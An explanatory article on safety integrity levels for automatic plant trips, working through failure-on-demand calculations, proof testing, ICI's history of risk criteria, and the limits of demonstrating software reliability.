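# Safety Integrity Levels and Numeric Failure Budgets for Automatic Safety Functions

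## What an automatic safety function does and how its failures are counted

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have automatic systems that close valves, cut power or shut off burners when a process leaves its safe limits, without waiting for an operator's approval. Each such protective action is called a safety instrumented function (SIF), and the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a plant's SIFs make up its safety instrumented system. A SIF may do nothing for years and then have to work within seconds. Its designers therefore start from the highest probability of failure the plant can accept and have to show that the finished function stays below it. These limits fall into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines them in two standards, IEC 61508 for electrical and electronic safety systems in general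 and IEC 61511 for the process industries.

### A high-pressure trip on a vessel

An imaginary vessel receives gas through a feed line. All figures here are illustrative. The vessel normally runs at 8 bar, and its walls may give way above 16 bar. A pressure transmitter sends its reading to a logic solver, a small computer used only for safety. When the reading reaches 12 bar, the logic solver switches off the current to a shutdown valve on the feed line. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring while the current flows, so cutting the current lets the air escape and the spring close the valve. The sequence takes perhaps five seconds.

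Once the feed is closed, the pressure cannot rise further and the vessel is in its safe state, the condition in which the hazard cannot develop. Some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, as Rausand notes in the lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems*. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates passive actions, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active ones, such as injecting an inhibitor into a reaction or starting emergency cooling. Active protection needs power or water when trouble occurs, so HSE counts those supplies as part of the protective system. The vessel's trip needs neither power nor water to close the valve. HSE also advises against self-resetting trips unless there is good reason for them, so the valve stays shut until an operator has found the cause and reopens it.

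The vessel also has an ordinary control system, with its own transmitter and valve, which continuously adjusts the feed to hold the pressure near 8 bar. Faults in that system usually show up soon because the pressure wanders. They are also a likely reason the vessel needs the trip, since a control valve can jam open and make the pressure climb. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of control systems, because a single fault in a shared part could both create a danger and disable the protection against it. If both systems on this vessel shared one transmitter and its reading froze at 8 bar, the controller would keep feeding gas and the logic solver would not detect a rise in pressure.

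### Failing to act, and acting without cause

In Rausand's account, a safety instrumented system must act when the process goes out of limits and stay inactive otherwise. It can fail at either. A plugged connection can freeze the transmitter's reading, an output of the logic solver can stick in the "on" position, or corrosion can seize the valve. These are dangerous failures because the feed stays open when it should close. A transmitter that drifts high, a burnt-out coil or a leaking air line closes the feed when the process is within limits, which engineers call a spurious trip.

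Failures in this second group are called "safe", but they are safe only with respect to the hazard in question, because the plant still loses production and has to restart. Designers try to make failures fall into this group. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, an account from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, describes the usual principle, "de-energize to trip", which means that the system must remain safe when it loses power or a circuit breaks. The vessel's valve follows this principle, so a cut cable causes a shutdown and leaves nobody exposed. The measures that define the four levels count only dangerous failures, so a function can meet its level and still stop the plant every month.

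A spurious trip is obvious at once, but many dangerous failures are not. The logic solver runs automatic self-tests, called diagnostics, that catch some of them, such as a transmitter signal outside the range a working instrument can produce. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these tests detect. But a reading frozen at 8 bar looks like a steady process, and a valve that has stood open for a year gives no sign of whether it can still close. Such failures are called dangerous undetected failures, and they stay hidden until a demand occurs or someone checks for them.

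A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden failures. For the vessel, a technician applies pressure to the transmitter, checks that the trip happens at 12 bar, times the valve, and puts everything back in service. Carrone's list of things to verify includes the trip set-point, the response time, every path through duplicated equipment, and the state of the system after the test. He also warns that frequent testing gives people more chances to make mistakes. HSE points out that where diagnostic coverage is low, the integrity of the function depends critically on the interval between proof tests.

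Failures also differ in their cause. Random hardware failures come from ageing or stress, as when a seal hardens or a component burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular device will fail, but a large group of similar devices has a failure rate. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance. If an engineer enters the trip point as 21 bar instead of 12, the function will fail at every demand until someone corrects the figure, even if the logic solver is replaced with an identical one loaded with the same settings. Carrone classes all software faults as systematic, since software does not wear out.

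Systematic failures, the kind built into a system, are common. IEC (2022), an overview of IEC 61508, cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent, so about two thirds of the systems were faulty before they entered service. The sample is too small for the exact shares to matter much, and it included machinery as well as chemical plant, but the finding that many faults precede service is hard to dismiss. According to the overview, designers in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failures, and the SIL concept exists because of systematic ones.

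In the introduction to IEC 61508-1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a designer claim the target figure for a function if the work has met all the standard's requirements. The claim therefore rests partly on failure rates and partly on the rigour of the engineering, which increases with each level. Carrone writes that good processes raise confidence but do not necessarily produce the stated level, and that nobody could prove it if they did.

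### Two measures of failure

A demand is an event that requires the function to act. For the vessel, that is any event that would raise the pressure above 12 bar. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the function does not work when a demand occurs. It is an average because the probability is lowest just after a proof test and rises until the next one.

An example with round numbers shows where the figure comes from. Suppose the trip suffers a dangerous undetected failure once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year with a test that finds everything. A failure is about equally likely at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for six months. Half a year in every hundred the trip is dead without anyone knowing, which makes the PFD 0.005. One divided by the PFD is the risk reduction factor, here 200. If demands come once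 in ten years, the frequency of an overpressure that the trip fails to stop is

0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year,

or once in 2,000 years. The failure budget is the share of a tolerable accident frequency that the function's own failures may use up. If the company has allowed this trip one such event in 1,000 years, a figure that it would take from a risk assessment, the design spends half its budget.

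The IEC overview gives a similar example of a hazard that would kill one person about once in ten years. A risk reduction of 80 lowers the frequency to about once in 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe.

The multiplication stops working when demands are frequent. At 100 demands a year, it gives half an accident a year for the same trip, even though the function breaks only once in a century. That is too high, because each breakdown can lead to at most one accident before people notice and repair it. With so many demands, one follows almost every dangerous failure before the next proof test, so the accident frequency is the frequency of dangerous failures. Such functions therefore need a different measure, dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The equipment maker Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints IEC's explanation,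 says that in low demand the required PFD follows from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate, while in the other modes the failure rate per hour is itself the accident rate.

The standard recognises three modes, which the certification company Intertek sets out in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026):

- Low demand: the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. The measure is PFD. A household smoke alarm belongs here, and so does the vessel's trip.
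- High demand: the function acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year. The measure is PFH. An interlock that stops a blade whenever a worker lifts its cover would usually qualify.
- Continuous: the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation, as fly-by-wire control does for an aircraft. The measure is again PFH.

Rausand gives a version of the low-demand definition with a second condition, that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. The factor of two is presumably there because a test finds a hidden failure after half a test interval on average, and if demands come more than twice as often as tests, the average wait for a demand is shorter than that. The definition in the 2010 edition, as Intertek quotes it, has only the yearly limit. Under that wording, a plant that tests its trip every five years and expects a demand every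 two years would still be in low demand, although a demand would typically reveal a fault before a test did.

The four levels in both measures are as follows.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand and continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
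| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns of failure figures match when demands come once a year. A function at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 fails at one demand in a hundred, so with yearly demands it lets through one accident in a hundred years. Carrone rounds the 8,760 hours in a year to 10,000, which gives about 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same border in the right-hand column. At other demand rates, the mode affects the SIL. The vessel's trip has a PFD of 0.005, which is within SIL 2. Under frequent demands, the yearly test no longer helps, and the same equipment is SIL 1, with about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

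IEC does not allow anyone to claim a PFD lower than 10⁻⁵ or a PFH lower than 10⁻⁹ for a single safety system, because it regards those values as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve. One dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years, which is far too rare to confirm by observing one system. At the other end of the scale, HSE does not accept a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about one in eleven years, for an ordinary control system unless it is treated as a safety system.

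HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best if exceptional care is taken over alarms, instructions and training. SIL 1 starts at one failure in ten demands, the same rate as the typical operator.

The trip is allowed to close the feed without human approval because engineers have set a failure budget that bounds the probability that it fails. IEC 61511-1, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017), sets requirements so that a system "can be confidently entrusted to achieve or maintain a safe state".

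### A level belongs to the whole function

IEC describes SIL as "a property of a safety function", which runs from the sensor to the final element. Suppliers sell transmitters, valves and logic solvers with a SIL on the certificate, but a SIL 3 logic solver does not by itself make a SIL 3 trip.

In an illustrative split, the vessel's PFD of 0.005 might consist of 0.0010 for the transmitter, 0.0001 for the logic solver and 0.0039 for the valve. Because the failure of any one part can defeat the function and the probabilities are small, the total is approximately their sum. The valve has the least electronics of the three but accounts for 78% of the total, while a perfect logic solver would lower the total only from 0.0050 to 0.0049. Duplicating a part changes the calculation and requires other formulas. HSE accepts that the levels on certificates help in judging a design if they come with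 the proof-test interval and diagnostic coverage they assume, but the level of the complete function must still be confirmed.

IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, includes communication links and any critical action by a human operator in the system that performs the safety function. It also requires a specification to state both what the function does and how reliably it does it. For the vessel, the first requirement would be that the shutdown valve closes the feed within five seconds of the pressure reaching 12 bar. The second would be that the function meets SIL 2, with a risk reduction factor of at least 100. A trip with a low PFD could meet the second requirement and still fail to protect the vessel because its valve takes a minute to close.

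One logic solver usually serves many functions. If the functions have different safety integrity levels, the strictest level applies to the entire shared system unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent.

### What the two standards cover

IEC 61508 is the general standard, first published in 1998 and now in its second edition, from 2010. It has seven parts: general requirements, hardware and systems, software, definitions, and three parts of methods and guidance. It applies across industries, from emergency shutdown in chemical plants to railway signalling and crane load indicators, and covers a system from first concept to decommissioning. It is also meant to serve as the basis for standards in particular sectors. It does not cover hazards of the equipment itself, such as electric shock, or medical equipment that complies with a separate IEC series.

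IEC 61511 covers the process sector, including chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation. IEC first published it in 2003, revised it in 2016 and amended it in 2017. A company that develops a new transmitter, or writes the software inside a logic solver, generally works to IEC 61508. The engineers who select those devices for the vessel, program the comparison with 12 bar in a restricted language, and install, test and maintain the trip generally work to IEC 61511.

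The introduction to that IEC standard recommends an inherently safe process over automatic protection wherever one is practical. For example, a vessel strong enough for the full pressure of its feed would need no trip. Neither standard prescribes the safety integrity level for a particular plant's function, so the owner has to work it out from the risk.

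## Setting numeric targets for plant trips, 1960s to 1987

British chemical companies learned to derive a trip's permitted failure probability from a risk in the late 1960s and early 1970s, a generation before either standard existed. Until then they mostly fitted trips by judgement. *An Approach to the Problems of Process Hazards in Plant Design* (1960) describes a careful version of that practice. Engineers prepared a hazard sheet for each item of plant, listing its maximum allowable pressure, possible hazards and hazard rating, with a space for protective devices. They used the rating to help decide whether to fit a trip, but could not work out from it how reliable the trip had to be or how often to test it.

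Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, had fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967, according to *Safety first* (2016), an article in the Society of Chemical Industry's magazine, C&I. In 1968 ICI appointed Trevor Kletz, a chemist who had managed plants, as its first technical safety adviser. He started a monthly safety newsletter. It grew from about 30 copies to several thousand in fourteen years, according to his own account, published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

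*The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, Gibson's 1977 paper from ICI's Mond Division, explains that companies had traditionally learned from incidents and written codes of practice to stop them recurring. In the larger plants of the 1960s, a single incident could do so much damage that waiting to learn from it was no longer acceptable.

Calculation came into the British chemical industry largely through trips. Lees's 1982 review, *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, illustrates this with the trip systems of ICI's ethylene oxide plant, which an engineer named Stewart had described. Ethylene oxide is made from ethylene and oxygen, which can explode in the wrong proportions. According to Lees, designers first used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, to choose an arrangement of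 instruments. Then they put frequencies on the branches and calculated how often the accident would happen. They then needed a risk criterion to compare that figure with.

Much of the method came from the nuclear industry. Green, who managed the Systems Reliability Service of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, presented it to chemical engineers in 1972 in *Quantitative Assessments of System Reliability*. He calculated the failure rate of a system from the rates of its parts. If the failure of any one part disables the equipment, the rates add. His table for nuclear installations gives 0.14 faults a year for a pressure switch, 0.95 for an electronic trip amplifier and 1.9 for a pneumatic shut-off valve, so a chain of all three would have about three faults a year, counting both safe and dangerous faults. Green also calculated hidden faults separately from revealed ones, which last only as long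 as the repair takes.

### Fractional dead time

Suppose the vessel's trip has a slightly worse valve than before, and hidden dangerous failures now disable the trip at an illustrative rate λ of 1.5 per million hours, or about once in 76 years. Technicians test the trip every τ hours. For now, assume that λ is constant, that the test finds every failure, and that testing and repair take no time.

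The trip works immediately after a test. The probability that it has failed by a time t later is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation is good as long as λt is much smaller than one. The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. Its average over the interval is half the final value:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

With yearly tests, τ is 8,760 hours and the average is

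0.0000015 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0066.

The exact exponential gives 0.0065. Engineers at the time called this average the fractional dead time, and later standards call it PFD.

If demands arrive at random, D times a year, the accident frequency is D × λτ/2. With one demand every ten years, an overpressure in the vessel would go unstopped about once in 1,500 years.

In *Safety Newsletter Number 28* (April 1971), Kletz explained this reasoning to plant staff without algebra. He estimated that most instrument trips developed a "fail-danger" fault about every 18 months, some fifty times the rate assumed for the vessel. If staff tested such a trip weekly, it would be dead for three and a half days in every 18 months, or 0.64% of the time. With one demand a year, a dangerous condition would arise about once in 150 years. Testing every four weeks raised the dead time to 2.6% and the frequency to about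 once in 39 years (the newsletter prints 33). With yearly tests, the trip was dead for a third of the time and let a dangerous condition through every three years, compared with one every year with no trip. The straight-line approximation is poor here, but yearly testing is still inadequate at the exact average of 27%.

In June 1982 J. A. Cass challenged the assumption of perfect tests in a note on trip reliability for ICI's *Summer Miscellany*, a later issue of the newsletter. He pointed out that a tester may forget to reopen the valve in the line to the pressure switch, which leaves the trip disabled until the next test. More tests mean more chances to forget, so a simple trip has a minimum dead time however often people test it. To get below that minimum, a plant needs a more complex system. Cass also asked operators to keep the demand rate down, because routinely filling a vessel until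 the high-level trip stops the flow creates demands that the original estimate did not include.

A test can also miss a fault that will stop a trip from working. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 58* describes a high-temperature trip that failed even though staff tested it regularly, and several months' production from a furnace was lost. The instrument's pointer had caught on the plastic front of its case before reaching the trip level. The newsletter advised making tests as much like real conditions as possible.

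A trip also gives no protection while it is out of service for testing. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 95*, from January 1977, reports an explosion at another company's plant, where a trip was designed to shut off the oxygen supply if the oxygen content of a mixture rose too high. The oxygen content rose too high while the trip was out of service for its daily test. Ten people were injured and the damage cost about £2 million. Each test took over an hour, so testing alone put the trip out of service for about one-twentieth of the time.

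If each test disables the trip for s hours, testing adds s/τ to the dead time. The total, λτ/2 + s/τ, is smallest when τ = √(2s/λ). With Kletz's fault rate of once in 18 months and a test of 1.2 hours, the best interval is about a week. Daily tests give a dead time of 5.1%, weekly tests 1.4% and monthly tests 2.9%.

### When demands come more often than tests

Multiplying the demand rate by the dead time overstates the accident frequency when several demands could arrive during one dead period, because people repair the trip after the first accident.

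H. J. de Heer of the Dutch State Mines published formulas for protective systems in 1973. Mogan, Gray and Stewart (1975), in *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*, a Canadian study of engines in gassy mines, derived them more simply and in a form that does not require the demand rate to be low. A hidden failure lasts half a test interval on average, and the probability that at least one demand arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−Dτ/2). For a reliable trip, the accident frequency is therefore approximately

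λ × (1 − e^(−Dτ/2)),

with all rates per year and τ in years. When demands are rare, the bracket is close to Dτ/2 and the formula reduces to the simple product. When they are frequent, the bracket approaches one and the accident frequency approaches λ. For the vessel's trip with yearly tests, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Demands per year | Simple product | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
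| 0.1 | one accident in 1,500 years | one in 1,600 years |
| 1 | one in 150 years | one in 190 years |
| 10 | one in 15 years | one in 77 years |
| 100 | one in 1.5 years | one in 76 years |

At one demand a year, the simple product is about a quarter too high, which errs on the side of caution. At ten demands a year, it is five times too high. At that rate the yearly test hardly affects the result, so the designer has to reduce the failure rate λ or test more often than demands arrive. The later standards therefore have separate measures for low and high demand.

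### How ICI chose a tolerable risk

A company that has calculated a rate of one explosion in 14 years still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Other industries had begun to publish limits. Green cites the Air Registration Board's requirement that the probability of a fatal automatic landing be no more than one in ten million. ICI wanted a measure of the risk to each worker and chose the fatal accident frequency rate (FAFR), the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure.

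Gibson explains the FAFR using a group of 1,000 men who each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years. Together they work 100 million hours, so an FAFR of 4 means that four of them die at work during their careers. The chemical industry's FAFR was 3.5, compared with 4 for British industry as a whole, 40 for coal mining and 67 for construction. The figure was 3 for staying at home and 57 for travelling by car.

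Kletz proposed that no single risk to a chemical worker should exceed about a tenth of the industry's figure, and ICI rounded this limit to 0.4. ICI's Mond Division found that hazardous chemicals or processes had caused only about half of the company's own deaths. The rest came from accidents such as falls, which no trip could prevent. The division therefore set a limit of 2 for all process risks together and kept the limit of 0.4 for any single risk in cases where engineers might not have identified every risk.

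Over a working year of 2,500 hours, an FAFR of 2 means a one in 20,000 chance of death, and an FAFR of 0.4 means one in 100,000. De Heer's criterion, as Mogan and colleagues apply it, also gives one in 100,000. It allows a hazard to add one per cent to the yearly risk of death for a worker in his twenties, which was about one in 1,000.

Bulloch's 1974 Mond Division paper, *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, shows how such a limit determines the reliability a trip needs. In his hypothetical plant, chlorine reacts with another gas, and too much chlorine can cause a detonation. Six causes, including control valve failures and a blocked gas line, create 1.41 demands on the trip a year. The trip fails to danger 1.2 times a year and operators test it monthly, so its fractional dead time is ½ × 1.2 × 1/12 = 0.05. Multiplying the demand rate by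 this fraction gives 0.071 detonations a year, or one in about 14 years.

Bulloch next calculates the risk to one operator. Each of four operators covers a quarter of the shifts and spends a sixth of his shift near the reactor, and Bulloch assumes that one detonation in 20 would kill an operator who is there. For a man working 2,200 hours a year, this gives an FAFR of 6.8, well above the limit. Keeping the operator away from the reactor and reducing the demands both proved impractical, but a £2,000 trip with one-fifteenth of the dead time cut detonations to one in about 210 years and the FAFR to 0.45, which kept the operator's total process risk within the criterion.

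The dead time fell from 0.05, in what is now the SIL 1 band, to 0.0033, in the SIL 2 band. With 1.41 demands a year, the trip would count as high demand under the later rules, but the simple product is still accurate here because the trip is tested monthly. The result depends on its inputs. For example, the improved trip would miss the target if a detonation killed one exposed operator in five instead of one in 20.

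### Objections to putting a number on deaths

ICI also calculated the value of a life implied by its safety spending. In Bulloch's example, the £2,000 was equivalent to about £500 a year and slightly reduced the risk to four operators, which worked out at £900,000 per life saved. The same calculation for past projects gave figures from tens of thousands of pounds to hundreds of millions. The company had evidently spent heavily to remove some remote risks when the same money could have saved far more lives elsewhere.

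An older view in the industry was that incidents must never happen, whatever the cost of preventing them. Gibson replied that only abandoning a project removes all its hazards, and that money spent on one intractable problem cannot be spent on others. A value of £100,000 per life would already have exceeded the £39,300 used for road schemes, but he expected critics to say that the industry was increasing its profits at the expense of employees' lives. He considered this a good argument for a higher figure and suggested a range up to £1 million. His argument for the FAFR limit did not involve cost, which he considered only where a plant could not reasonably meet that limit.

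Bulloch also found something inadequate in a purely economic argument and kept the cost calculation as a secondary test. He observed that if a fireman's life were worth only tens of thousands of pounds, society should let its fire service take far greater risks.

Targets were harder to set for accidents that could kill many people at once. Some writers wanted a stricter limit for them. Gibson saw no logical reason for one, since one death every 100 years and 100 deaths every 10,000 years give the same average. Lees reports that such averages often failed to persuade objectors at public inquiries. Some doubted the figures, with good reason, because data were sparse and a shared cause of failure could raise the accident frequency by orders of magnitude. Others accepted the figures but considered any risk of such a large accident too great. Lees thought it probably futile to answer them with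 further refinements, and proposed more varied safeguards and closer attention to near misses.

ICI's reply is convincing on how to spend a safety budget, because refusing to count deaths does not prevent them. It is less convincing on who has the right to set the limit, because the company imposing the risk chose the number, and Gibson admitted that the division reached its FAFR of 2 subjectively. For the public, who had not agreed to work in the industry, he suggested a much lower range, 0.001 to 0.02, and asked for a wider debate.

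### Programmable electronics

These calculations suited switches, relays and valves, whose failure rates engineers could estimate from records. By the 1980s computers were taking over sequences that fixed wiring or operators had handled. Margetts (1987) discusses software for a reactor whose trip drops the contents into a tank of cold water, and considers it vital to draw logic charts before writing the program. An error in the chart is a systematic failure with no rate to enter as λ, and proof tests will miss it if they never create the conditions in which it matters. Pearson (1992) still warned that the effect of software errors on a plant's overall integrity needed careful consideration.

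An inspector could therefore no longer judge a computer-based trip by its fractional dead time alone. HSE needed another way to assess such systems and began writing guidance, which led to its 1987 guidelines on programmable electronic systems.

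## Software and design errors that failure rates do not cover, 1987 to 2000

Software does not wear out, so an error in a program is present from its first day in service. The program fails whenever its inputs trigger that error and works the rest of the time.

Suppose the vessel's logic solver reads the pressure once a second, and the programmer has set it to discard, as electrical noise, any reading more than 0.5 bar away from the last one it accepted. When the pressure rises slowly, each reading is close to the one before, and the trip works at 12 bar. But if the control valve jams wide open, the pressure may climb by 0.6 bar a second. The program discards the first high reading and keeps 8 bar as the last accepted value. Every later reading is further from 8 bar, so the program discards those too, and the feed stays open until the vessel bursts. A correct program would have stopped the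 rise at about 15 bar.

The dead-time formulas do not cover this error. Technicians raise the test pressure slowly with a hand pump, so the trip passes every proof test, and testing it weekly instead of yearly would not reveal the error. A second, identical logic solver would discard the same readings. If 2% of demands are fast enough to trigger the error (an illustrative figure), it adds 0.02 to the PFD, which is twice the upper limit of SIL 2 even if the hardware never fails.

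### HSE's three criteria

Six years before its 1987 guidelines, HSE had issued a small booklet on computer safety called *Microprocessors in Industry*, according to Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, a paper by an HSE specialist. The guidelines judged a safety system on three criteria:

- Configuration is the way channels and separate systems are arranged. A reviewer looks for any single fault, in hardware or software, that could defeat all the protection at once. A mechanical relief valve on the vessel would count in its favour here, because it runs no program.
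- Reliability concerns random hardware failures, and engineers could calculate it much as ICI had calculated dead time.
- Overall quality concerns the care people took over specification, design, programming, installation and maintenance.

Only reliability can be expressed as a failure rate. Reviewers have to judge quality by how people did the work, because no final test can establish it. Brazendale explains that a computer has too many possible failure modes to test fully, and that a set of inputs the designer never tried may occur in service. He concludes that the emphasis has to be on preventing mistakes. Refineries had used computers for ordinary control for years, but because of such worries they had left direct protection to relief valves and relays until shortly before he wrote.

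### How many successful tests support a claim

Testing can still put a number on a program if the tests resemble the demands it will meet in service. Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test is a random draw from the mix of demands that the plant will produce. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester runs so many tests that a program as bad as p would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

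(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The last column of the table assumes that a simulator can run one demand a minute.

| Claimed limit on p | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Testing time for 95% |
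|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |

For a function that works continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of demands. A program with failure rate λ runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once per billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 34 years.

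The rule depends heavily on the tests being representative. If 2% of the vessel's demands are fast, 300 demands drawn from the true mix would expose the noise filter with a probability of 99.8%, but tests using only slow pressure rises would never expose it. The rule also requires that no test fails. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p, and if a programmer corrects the error, the tests have to start again on the new version.

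### Two arguments from 1993

Aviation already had software reliability targets at the strictest end of this scale. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

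Reliability growth models are one possible way to shorten testing. They use the record of errors found so far to predict how often the corrected program will fail. In one experiment with six programs, removing six errors from one program reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. But a flight program that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program in the experiment would reach that level only after its 23rd correction. Finding the last necessary error alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the six programs, because the errors that remain late in testing rarely show up.

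Another way was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10⁸ hours. If they don't, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours, a million times more often. Independence is a fair assumption for separate electronic boxes with separate power supplies, but it is harder to defend for programs, because the programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult.

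John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The experiment could detect this only because the versions were fairly unreliable, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average. With very reliable versions, a century of testing could produce no joint failures even if the joint failure rate were a thousand times too high.

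Part of this argument does not apply to low-demand trips. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to reach its first expected failure at the same 10⁻⁹ level. They call these figures optimistic, since a slow system usually takes longer to run each input and someone must check every answer. They also leave slow systems out of their main conclusion. Testing can readily show whether the vessel's trip, with one demand in ten years, meets a target of 0.01 or 0.001, if the simulated demands are realistic.

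Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a run without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no useful prior belief, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours with probability

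t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand. By the same formula, the observer can be 95% sure only of the next 53 hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure or start with a very strong belief that the system is reliable.

Confidence in a program could come from its development method, so Littlewood and Strigini estimate how much confidence a good record justifies. If a method has produced n programs, all successful, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and that assumes the new project is similar to the old ones, which nobody knew how to measure for software. Adding good test results to a good development record helps,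 but in their view it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

It is difficult to know in advance that software will be extremely reliable, though neither paper claims that such software is impossible. Until a large outage in January 1990, American telephone switches had met a limit of three minutes' downtime per year. The two London and Pisa researchers do not regard 10⁻⁹ per hour as an absurd requirement, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a one in ten chance of a failure. They suggest designing the plant so that software never has to be that reliable, with simple safety functions kept separate from the rest. British nuclear guidance already took a similar approach, under which safety-critical software could not be assumed to have a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand. A program with that limit and a separate mechanical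 safeguard can together achieve a level of reliability that nobody could demonstrate for the program alone.

### The errors in 34 incidents

All this testing compares a program with what someone wanted it to do. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet first published in 1995, suggests that people often specified this wrongly. The study of 34 control-system incidents mentioned earlier, which is in the booklet, sorted them by the phase in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists each phase's share of the incidents, and these shares correspond to approximately the following numbers.

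| Phase | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

*Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) retells one of HSE's cases, which involved a computer-controlled batch reactor. The specification required the computer to leave every controlled variable unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. The computer was also supposed to increase the flow of cooling water as soon as catalyst had been added to the reactor. A fault occurred just after the catalyst was added, and the computer kept the cooling water at its old rate. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and discharged the contents to the atmosphere.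 Somebody had carried out a hazard analysis, but evidently had not considered what would happen if the variables were held constant at that point. The program did what its specification required, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

HSE did not choose the 34 incidents at random, because the booklet was meant to raise awareness through case studies of preventable failures. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true share of specification errors anywhere between about 30% and 60%. Choosing one primary cause for each incident also takes judgement. And a count of accidents by phase cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the systems that worked. Brazendale, who used the figures before the booklet came out, says they are not statistically significant, though he adds that several studies of software projects also traced most faults to the specification.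 The study supports putting effort into specifications, but it is a poor basis for saying that specification matters three times as much as programming.

### Numbers for hardware, graded techniques for software

Readers of the 1987 guidelines wanted a general standard, which led to work on the draft then known as IEC 1508. The draft had to cover both hardware, which has failure rates, and software, which does not. Brazendale reports that the draft recognised a great danger in "the numbers game", because common-cause failures and design errors limit what a system can achieve, whatever the calculated figure.

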